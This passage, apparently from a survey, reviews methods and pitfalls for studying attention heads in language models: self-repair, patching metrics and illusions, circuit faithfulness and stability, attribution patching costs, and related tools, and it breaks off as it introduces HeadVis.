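Later heads and MLPs can also compensate for a removed head, an effect called self-repair. Wang and colleagues first noticed it in the IOI circuit. When they removed the name-mover heads, "backup" heads began to copy the name.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each attention layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely token. They then ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much that logit dropped. The drop should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation can also disrupt later layers, but in most cases it was smaller.

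Two kinds of response explained the difference. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLPs, which lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, also lowered it less once the attention layer that had promoted it was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation.

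Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, so Rushing and Nanda repeated the test with single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

In the example above, this is $-0.21 - (-0.5) = 0.29$. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work. Sometimes the later components more than made up for the loss. On average, normalisation alone offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

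Heads that lower logits also contribute to self-repair. If a researcher removes the heads that promote a name, a copy-suppression head has less to suppress, so the correct name's logit falls less than expected. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that two such heads in GPT-2 small accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the three name movers were removed. Much of what looks like a backup system may therefore be heads responding as usual to a changed input.

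Rushing and Nanda informally observed that self-repair does not seem to occur for previous-token and induction heads. If that is right, an ablation that has little effect is better evidence against a supposed induction head than against a supposed name mover.

Rushing and Nanda argue that a circuit search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they would usually stand out even if self-repair hid half of their effect. A search is more likely to miss borderline heads and heads on narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete. Self-repair might also explain the gap between direct and total effects that puzzled Lieberum and colleagues in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. But the experiments designed to measure self-repair used models from 2023 or earlier with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they do not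 show how strong it is in current models.

The best remedy is to report a head's direct effect alongside its ablation effect, and to ablate the head together with its suspected backups. Kadem and Zheng note that the usual tests of an explanation assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. This assumption fails when two heads do the same job. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 experiments, so researchers need to choose which pairs to test. The heads whose direct effects rise after the first ablation are obvious candidates for the second.

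### The corrupted prompt and the metric

Activation patching measures how much of the difference between two prompts passes through a head, so the result depends on how the prompts differ. Suppose the corrupted version of the IOI sentence has "Mary gave a drink to" in place of "John gave a drink to". Both prompts then contain a repeated name, so a head that only signals that some name has occurred twice would produce the same output on both, and patching it would change nothing. If the corrupted prompt has three different names, the same head could look essential.

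Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the noise in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5 and found different circuits at different noise levels. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. A result from one noise level may therefore not hold at another.

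The metric can also hide an effect. If a patch lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, the logit difference stays the same even if the model now prefers a third word. Probability can hide a change in the logit difference when the model is very confident. If "Mary" and "John" are the only plausible answers and the logit difference falls from 8 to 6, the probability of "Mary" falls only from 99.97% to 99.75%. Reporting both measures, for at least two kinds of corruption, would show whether a conclusion depends on the metric or the corruption.

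### Pathways that patching switches on

Researchers sometimes patch one direction within a component's output because they want to know where it stores a particular piece of information. This can produce the expected change through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, the network computes

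$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first neuron follows the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because its value is always zero. Only the third affects the output.

Now we can patch from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1, along the direction that weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and by 0 in $h_2$, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for input 5, so the direction seems to carry the information. But if we patch both neurons completely, the values become $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1.

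Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a later study of learned interventions, cites IOI results from Makelov and colleagues in which patching one direction in an MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%.

Patching a head's entire output avoids this problem, because the values come from a real run and the dormant part stays dormant. For a single direction, Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part that has no connection to later computation and patching again. In the example, this leaves only $h_2$, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. An effect that survives is evidence against the illusion. They also compare how much each part of the direction varies across normal inputs.

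Two simpler checks are less reliable. The size of the edit does not reveal the problem, since it never exceeds the full difference between the two runs. A larger effect than patching the whole component is a warning sign, but the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider valid also has a larger effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes a published reply arguing that effects through such pathways can still be meaningful. These effects may show what a model could do, but not what it did on the original prompt.

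### Faithfulness scores that depend on the test

A circuit's faithfulness score describes the circuit and the experiment together. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or into each head's queries, keys and values
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths from input to output
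- what value to insert
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal prompt or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

A comparison of seven well-known studies found that each differed from all the others in at least one choice of method. In tests on existing circuits, including the IOI circuit, small and apparently reasonable changes to the method often led to very different scores.

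A circuit's score can depend on whether the test ablates components or connections. Suppose a circuit has heads A, B and C, and the proposed mechanism runs from A to B and from B to C. If a researcher ablates only the components outside the circuit, A can still send information directly to C, which helps the score even though that path is not part of the mechanism. Ablating the connections outside the mechanism removes that path. Wang and colleagues described connections between heads in the IOI circuit, but their figure of 87% comes from a test that ablated components.

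Restoring information can be a lenient test for a similar reason. If a researcher runs a corrupted prompt and inserts the circuit's normal outputs, those outputs can reach the model's output through connections outside the circuit. Running the normal prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit prevents this. Miller and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what they claim about a circuit, but don't recommend one method for all purposes.

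Scores for individual prompts need even more care. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the task metric between the corrupted and the normal prompt. For one subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, $U$ was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger one. Such values look like a complete failure, but they occur mainly when $Q_{\text{model}}$ is close to zero. If the circuit misses the model's behaviour by 0.05, then $U$ is 0.1 when $Q_{\text{model}}$ is 0.5, and 20 when $Q_{\text{model}}$ is 0.0025. The remedy is to report the unscaled gap as well. Dividing the average gap by the average behaviour, as the 87% figure does, also limits the influence of such prompts.

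### Circuits that change with the sample

A circuit search scores every connection on many prompts, averages the scores and keeps the connections with the highest averages. To test how stable the result is, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and with a gradient-based estimate it was often larger than the mean.

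Averaging over prompts reduces this variation but does not remove it. With a standard deviation equal to the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts should be accurate to about 3%. The search then applies a cut-off, and even a small error can move a connection from just above it to just below.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much the circuits change by drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts and repeating the search on each. They did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the circuits' connections. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

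| Source of the new datasets | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Generating new prompts | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Changing the search settings had larger effects. In the chat version of Llama, the overlap with a typical circuit fell to 0.07 for IOI and 0.09 for greater-than. These low figures are less striking given how tiny the circuits were. The sizes in the paper imply that the two IOI circuits had nine and six connections and shared one, which gives $1/14 = 0.07$. The greater-than circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained the smaller. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on about 70% to 80% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour.

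Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that part of the instability comes from the search method. Their version weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that point, and it produced circuits at least as stable under resampling as the standard method's. Instability caused by wording is harder to deal with. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues reported an overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, but they averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the subject-verb task, so the two results are compatible.

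In one case, Wu, Tonin and Cevher took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and patched it in another, where it encouraged singular verbs. Gao's team trained models to have few connections, which did not solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. This may be too pessimistic for claims about heads, because two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently, and the Jaccard index gives trivial and vital connections equal weight. Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits might have a stable core even when their other parts change. A study of one head should therefore report how often that head appears in the circuit across resampled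 datasets and templates.

### Four kinds of evidence for a role

Even a sound intervention may support a weaker claim than the one a researcher makes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four findings that often appear together as evidence for a head's role:

- Necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
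- Same-prompt repair: after an ablation, restoring the head's original output undoes the damage.
- Cross-prompt transfer: moving the head's output into another prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation.

Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times, with questions about facts as a control. For each task, he set one head at a time to zero and ranked the heads by selectivity, the damage to that task minus the largest damage to any other task. He then combined the five most selective heads. These sets were clearly selective in 13 of the 18 model-task pairs, counting the control as a task.

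The clearest example is clock-time arithmetic in Qwen. Removing the top five heads made the correct answer about 6.5 times less probable (a drop of 1.875 nats in log-probability), compared with at most 1.6 times (0.486 nats) on the control tasks. For the most important of the five, head 0 in layer 0, restoring the output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's positions repaired only 6%. The head therefore seems to matter while the model processes the prompt.

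Quirke then moved this head's output from a question that required adding time to one that required subtracting it. The log-probability of the first question's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which makes it about 3.4 times as probable. When both questions required the same operation, the increase was 1.338 nats. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more probable. The head's output evidently carried general information about the first question, and the experiment gives no sign that it carried the operation. Without the same-operation comparison, the first result would have suggested that the head carries the instruction to add.

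A head in layer 0 was perhaps an unlikely place to find the operation, since such heads may serve many unrelated tasks, as in Venkatesh's Qwen results. But heads in later layers failed the transfer test too:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in source answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0·H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, number properties | L0·H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
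| Llama, comparisons | L8·H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6·H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25·H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8·H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 (controls moved similarly) |

Decodability was especially weak evidence. Classifiers identified the task from the selected heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well. Information about the task is apparently available in many places, whether or not the model uses it there.

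Quirke ran two positive controls to check whether the transfer test would have detected a reusable computation if there had been one. In the first, he inserted a known function vector into a Qwen prompt that did not say which comparison to make, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. In the second, he trained three small two-layer transformers on addition and subtraction, each from a different random seed. One developed a compact internal signal for the operation. Inserting that signal switched the answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two had no strong signal of this kind, so he could not use them to test the method.

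Neither control matches the main experiment, in which a head's output had to override an explicit instruction in a large model. The instruction can also affect the answer through unpatched heads, MLPs and positions. A head might therefore carry part of the operation even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

A failed transfer also does not show that a head has no role for a more basic reason, which is that a head's weights largely determine what it does, while its output contains only the result for one input. An induction head that has just found "sat" writes information about "sat" into the residual stream. Moving that output into another prompt might raise the probability of "sat" there, but would not make the model continue a different pattern. The head would fail a test for transferring a reusable computation, although its role is well established. Other roles, such as supporting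 the answer or preserving information from the prompt, also need not involve an instruction that works in other prompts.

Quirke's coverage is also limited. He ran the full transfer test with matched controls for only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task. Each task had 25 questions built from fixed templates, and the early transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. The initial search used zero ablation, so it may have favoured heads whose removal causes unusual activations.

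A follow-up tested Qwen on questions such as $(a + b) \times c$. It inserted a direction in the residual stream that separated addition from subtraction, to switch the model from addition to subtraction or the reverse. The model gave the answer for the other operation in 0 of 32 trials for each switch. This rules out a success rate above about 11% for the intervention, although it barely affected the output for one of the two switches. A matching test in Llama failed for technical reasons. The experiments show that the first three kinds of evidence can occur without the fourth, but not how often this happens in general.

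### What a claim about a head should report

Quirke recommends naming the exact evidence behind a role claim, and Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a circuit is. Together with the checks above, this suggests a minimum that depends on the strength of the claim:

- To claim that a head matters for a task, researchers should report its effect under two kinds of ablation, at least one of them other than zero ablation. They should compare this with random heads from the same layer, unrelated tasks and the loss on ordinary text, where a head may behave differently.
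- To claim that a head does not matter, they should also report its direct effect and the result of removing it together with likely backups.
- To claim that a head passes on particular information, they should state the corrupted prompt, the metric and the direction of patching, and repeat the test with an alternative to each. If they patch only part of the head's output, they should test for a dormant pathway.
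- To claim that a head belongs to a circuit, they should report how often it appears across at least 100 resampled datasets and under several wordings. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8 before calling a whole circuit stable, which their own resampled circuits do not reach on average.
- To claim that a head carries a reusable computation, they should show that transfer changes the model's answer, and does so more than transfers between prompts with the same computation or the same answer. A negative result needs a positive control in the same setting.

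## Which methods remain affordable on large models?

On a large model, even one full round of patching can take too much compute, and checking a claim about a head against other prompts, metrics and kinds of ablation multiplies the number of experiments. Gradient-based estimates reduce the number of runs by a factor of a thousand or more. They are accurate enough to shortlist heads for exact patching, but less reliable for measuring how much each head matters.

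### The cost of exact patching

Patching one head on one prompt takes one run of the model. Patching every head separately takes 144 runs for GPT-2 small and 5,120 for a model with 80 layers of 64 heads, such as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. With 100 prompts, the larger model takes 512,000 runs. Repeating this at 154 checkpoints, the number Pythia offers, would take about 79 million runs.

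The number of connections grows much faster. Each head can read the output of every earlier component through its queries, keys or values, which makes three connections per pair. Each MLP and the final output have one connection from every earlier component, and the token embeddings count as a component too. A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads and one MLP per layer therefore has

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\Big[3H\big(1+(H+1)\ell\big) + \big(1+(H+1)\ell+H\big)\Big] + 1 + (H+1)L$$

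connections. For GPT-2 small this gives 32,491, the figure that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, report. For 80 layers of 64 heads it gives 39.7 million. The larger model has 36 times as many heads but about 1,200 times as many connections.

Testing each token position separately multiplies the number of tests by the prompt length. Patching each head's query, key, value and output individually at every position of a 1,024-token prompt takes about 21 million patches in the 80-layer model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number at 2.7 billion for single MLP neurons in Chinchilla.

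### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in 2022, estimates all these effects at once. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on the altered prompt. Let $L(a)$ be the measure of the model's behaviour as this activation varies, with the original prompt as input. For a small change, $L$ is nearly a straight line, so

$$L(a') - L(a) \approx (a'-a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

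The left side is the effect of exact patching. For each pair of prompts, the right side takes one forward pass on each prompt to get $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients in training) to get the derivative for every component. For 100 pairs, that makes 200 forward and 100 backward passes, however many heads the model has.

The straight-line assumption fails when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first has a matching score 8 higher than the second. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.9997. Patching in a key from the altered prompt changes the difference from 8 to −2, and the weight falls to 0.12, a true change of −0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at a difference of 8, with a slope of 0.000335, so the estimated change is $-10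 \times 0.000335$, or about −0.003. The estimate is about 260 times too small, so a query or key that strongly affects the output can look irrelevant.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the computation after that. In the example, the estimate then uses the true change of −0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less compute than two forward passes.

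Their second fix handles effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component's direct effect is 5 and its effect through later layers is −4.5, so its total effect is 0.5. If the estimate of the second effect is 10% too large, at −4.95, the total comes out as 0.05, ten times too small. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute a new estimate for each blocked layer, and average the absolute values. When the blocked layer carries most of the opposing effect, the new estimate reveals the component's importance. This may also expose some components that self-repair would hide.

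The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is mixed. The second repair greatly improved the ranking of three neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as we would expect if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

The version with both repairs is called AtP\*. The second repair adds one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

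### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues address the flat-gradient problem for connections. Ordinary attribution patching estimates the effect of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as the change in $u$'s output times the gradient at $v$'s input. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages that gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

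$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and altered prompts, and $x$ and $x'$ are the prompts' token embeddings. Hanna and colleagues found five steps sufficient. In the softmax example, five equal steps put the score difference at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average slope at these points is 0.075, which gives an estimated change of −0.75, much closer to the true −0.88. (In a real model, blending the embeddings need not change the score in equal steps.)

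The table shows the approximate number of passes for 100 prompt pairs in a model with 80 layers of 64 heads, calculated from the descriptions above.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every head | 512,000 | none |
| Exact patching of every connection | 4 billion | none |
| Attribution patching | 200 | 100 |
| AtP\* | up to 400 | 8,100 (about half with reuse) |
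| EAP-IG with five steps | 600 to 700 | 500 |

### How well the estimates match exact patching

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, ran exact patching on them in that order, and counted the runs needed to find the components with the largest actual effects. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives they tried, which included patching components in blocks or random subsets. Many of the important components it missed were queries and keys, and recomputing the softmax recovered most of them. The method did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text fragments, so it does not seem to need a carefully matched pair of prompts.

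The second repair helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using only the softmax repair to study heads across a set of prompts, which also takes much less compute.

These tests covered three prompt pairs and two small prompt sets, one of them a version of IOI with 120 pairs. They checked the order of the estimates but not their size, so a researcher who wants to know how much a head matters still has to patch it. Patching also removes false positives from the shortlist, but important heads missing from it are harder to find. Kramár and colleagues address this by patching random subsets of the remaining components and calculating an upper limit on the largest effect the shortlist could have missed. This check would also work on models too large for a full sweep.

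Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with exact patching of all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on six tasks. EAP-IG's estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, always higher than that of ordinary attribution patching. But both methods had large errors, and EAP-IG's were not consistently smaller. Ordinary attribution patching ranked the full set of connections more accurately, and EAP-IG was generally better only at identifying the 50 or so most important ones.

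That advantage can determine whether a circuit works. On subject-verb agreement, circuits from ordinary attribution patching had no faithfulness until they included 1,000 connections, because the method missed an essential connection that EAP-IG found, from the token embeddings to the first MLP. On IOI, however, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the researchers scored connections by logit difference, while exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8. Much of the evidence about named heads comes from IOI, so a gradient-based search on that task needs to be followed by exact patching.

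### Benchmarks for circuit discovery

Comparing methods requires common tasks and a common score. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits. The best were attribution methods and mask optimisation, which trains a set of switches to determine which components to keep. A second part tests methods for locating a concept in a model's activations. A supervised method did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's own neurons.

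The benchmark became the basis of a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well for finding circuits. The success of filtering fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that effects vary widely between prompts.

The competition scored circuits by their faithfulness at a range of sizes, so its ranking depends on a measure that can change with how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

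### Gradient attribution in machine translation

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) applies gradients to translation that depends on earlier sentences. To translate "it" into German, for example, a model must use the grammatical gender of the noun that "it" refers to. The researchers gave a model a correct translation and versions with one word changed, and counted the model as right if it assigned the correct version the highest probability.

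Maka and colleagues wanted to find heads that would improve accuracy if they attended more to a relevant word. The exact test forces a head to put 99% of its attention on that word and measures accuracy again. With ten relations between words, such as from a pronoun to the earlier noun, a model with 1,344 heads needs 13,440 tests. They instead calculated how the loss would respond to slightly more attention for each combination of head and relation, then ran the exact test only on the top 3% of combinations.

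For EuroLLM-9B on one German test set, the reported time was 5,824 GPU hours for the full sweep and 175 for the gradient-based method. The gradient calculation took 39 minutes, and the exact tests of the shortlist took nearly all the rest. For Gemma 3 1B, which has only 104 heads, the time fell from 537 hours to 21.

The loss function mattered a great deal. Maka and colleagues measured the ranking with average precision, which is 1 if every combination that clearly improves accuracy ranks above all the others. Using the usual training loss, average precision was below 0.04 in six of seven tests. Their own loss compares the probabilities of the right and wrong words, and counts only cases where the model is wrong:

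$$\max\big(0,\; \max_i P(\text{wrong word}_i) - P(\text{right word})\big)$$

With this loss, average precision was between 0.45 and 0.68. The gradients for single examples often changed sign as attention increased, but averages over a dataset behaved more regularly. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the researchers could run the exact comparison for only five relations, which they had selected using the smaller EuroLLM model.

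The method takes little compute, so they could extend the analysis to 50 combinations of four linguistic phenomena (gender, formality, omitted verbs and inflection), four target languages and four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The 18 formality and inflection tests gave no statistically significant improvements. In the other tests, some heads helped across several languages and relations. Other heads already attended strongly to the relevant word, but forcing them to attend more, or in some cases less, made no clear difference.

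Unlike patching, this method can show that a head could help if it attended to a certain word, even if the model does not normally use the head that way. Training can sometimes make the change in attention permanent. In EuroLLM-1.7B, forcing one head's attention raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, and training the head to attend that way raised it by 2.7. For another head, forcing raised accuracy by 3.6 points and training by 1.0.

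Maka and colleagues also tried the approach on IOI, with a different loss because EuroLLM-1.7B already solved 99.9% of the examples. The gradients had a correlation of 0.67 with the exact change in logit difference, and the top 3% of combinations ranked by gradient included the 37 with the largest gains.

### A learned model of attention patterns

Some methods look for recurring types of attention pattern. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treated each pattern as an image. They hid half of each image and trained a vision model to reconstruct it, using 72 million patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Training took less than 100 GPU hours. They rescaled the patterns logarithmically so that the few tokens that receive most of the attention would not dominate the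 result.

The vision model also reconstructed attention patterns from StarCoder2 models it had not been trained on, though with up to 40% more error than a vision model trained on those patterns. Attention patterns have the same format in every language model, so one vision model might work for several of them.

Katzy and colleagues then grouped each head's patterns into clusters and used the clusters to predict whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of Java code correctly. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The predictions were 55% to 60% accurate for names and text strings, and just over 70% accurate for line endings in the largest model. Attention patterns evidently contain some information about errors, but not much for most tasks.

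The classifier also identified which heads mattered most for its predictions. Setting some of these heads to zero corrected more completions than it made wrong. In the best case, correct completions rose by 271 out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points. But the test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong completions. A model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose, so the gain in ordinary use could be much smaller or negative. Removing hundreds of these heads left the model with no correct answers, while removing random heads caused a gradual decline.

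Each input was 256 tokens of Java code. Katzy and colleagues present their method as a way to choose heads for closer study. It cannot explain what a head does.

### Reading a head without a task

All these methods look for heads that matter for a chosen task. Gould and colleagues' test for successor heads needs only the weights, and the same idea works for other functions. Without the first MLP, and ignoring layer normalisation, the matrix

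$$W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

has one entry for every pair of tokens (the one the head attends to and the one whose logit changes). A researcher can take a list of word pairs, such as countries and capitals, and check how often the right capital is among the head's highest logits. This takes a few matrix multiplications per head, and the cost does not depend on the length of any text.

Like the successor test, this leaves out where the head attends. It also assumes each token reaches the head unchanged, which is a poor assumption in later layers, where the residual stream at a token's position may contain much more than the token itself.

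In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) use a head's outputs on real text instead of its weights. Each row of the unembedding matrix is a direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of one token. Their algorithm picks the one that best matches the head's outputs over many texts, then the one that best accounts for the remainder, and so on. For one head in layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the first five tokens were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". For another head, the tokens were months.

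Basile and colleagues find the heads for a concept using only the directions for words on a list, such as country names. They score each head by the share of the variance in its outputs that these directions explain. The method doesn't require altered prompts or gradients, but it does require suitable text to run through the model. For country names, they used questions from a trivia dataset.

They tested the scores by reversing the sign of the selected heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads in Mistral-7B, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer is a country and had less effect on other questions. When they instead chose heads by the average logit they gave to country names, performance fell equally on both kinds of question. When they selected heads using a list of offensive words, reversing 32 of them cut the number of toxic responses to 66% of the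 original on one dataset and 49% on another. After reversing random heads, the figures were 113% and 95%.

Reversing a head's output is more drastic than setting it to zero, so it may disrupt later layers and exaggerate the head's importance. The random heads partly control for this. The scores also depend on the word list. They favour heads that write recognisable words, so a previous-token head that passes information only to later heads could score zero on every list.

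### Memory, software and missing checkpoints

Gradient methods need fewer runs, but each run takes more memory because the backward pass requires keeping activations from the whole model. In Maka and colleagues' German gender test, EuroLLM-9B used 26 gigabytes for an ordinary evaluation and 58 for the gradients, even with a smaller batch. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters alone take up 2 terabytes, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

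Researchers also need software that can read and replace activations while the model runs. Hanna and colleagues used TransformerLens, a library built for this purpose, on a model that fits on one GPU. When a model is spread over dozens of GPUs, the software must coordinate these reads and replacements across all of them and also run the backward pass. Software for serving large models to users usually has no backward pass, and its fast attention routines never store the full attention pattern.

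Storing attention patterns is impractical for long texts because each pattern has one entry for every pair of positions, so its size grows with the square of the text's length. The table shows the memory needed to store all the patterns in a model with 5,120 heads, at two bytes per entry.

| Length of text | Full patterns | Attention from the last token only |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 0.7 gigabytes | 3 megabytes |
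| 1,000 tokens | 10 gigabytes | 10 megabytes |
| 100,000 tokens | 102 terabytes | 1 gigabyte |

Even without the half that is always zero, whole attention patterns are too large to use at 100,000 tokens. Tests that need attention from only a few positions, such as the retrieval score, remain feasible at that length. Methods that use the whole pattern, such as Katzy and colleagues', would have to work on short texts or compressed patterns.

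Compute is no longer the main obstacle to studying training. Attribution patching on 100 prompt pairs at 154 checkpoints would take about 46,000 passes, compared with 79 million for exact patching of every head in the 80-layer model. But few developers publish checkpoints, and storage may be one reason. One copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving a copy every 20 updates for the first 2,000 updates, often enough to observe induction heads forming, would require 14 terabytes.

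A developer could avoid most of this by calculating the scores during training and publishing only those. One prefix-matching score for each of 5,120 heads takes about 20 kilobytes per checkpoint. Outside researchers could then see when heads form in a large model, but they would need the weights to test new hypotheses or intervene on the heads.

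## Is the single head the right unit to study?

A score for every head is informative only if the head is a meaningful part of the model. The architecture gives some reason to think it is, since a researcher can remove one head and leave the rest of its layer running. Every transformer has heads, so researchers can also use them to compare models. Smaller units that researchers extract by training a second network lack this advantage because they depend on that network's training settings.

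Heads have also proved useful in practice. Tan and colleagues cite early studies by Voita, Michel and others that found heads for position, syntax and rare words, and could prune most of the remaining heads with little loss of quality. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) broke a model's weights into much smaller components and still recovered several heads of the IOI circuit in their known roles. For example, ablating the components that respond to "John" greatly reduced a duplicate-token head's attention to the earlier "John". But the paper found no component specific to "Mary", so its account of the name-mover heads is less complete.

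A single head may be the wrong unit to study because heads and functions may not match one to one. Some heads are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated things. For instance, some successor heads also complete acronyms and copy words. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-1B using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. In head 25 of layer 11, one part links words such as "pumpkin" to words such as "Halloween", while other parts respond to position.

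The opposite mismatch is attention superposition, in which one behaviour is spread across several heads and no single head shows it clearly. The evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for polysemantic heads.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined four heads of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a wide range of text. HeadVis, an interactive tool they built at Anthropic, displays a head's attention patterns and breaks down its attention scores and outputs into features from a learned dictionary of 10 million.

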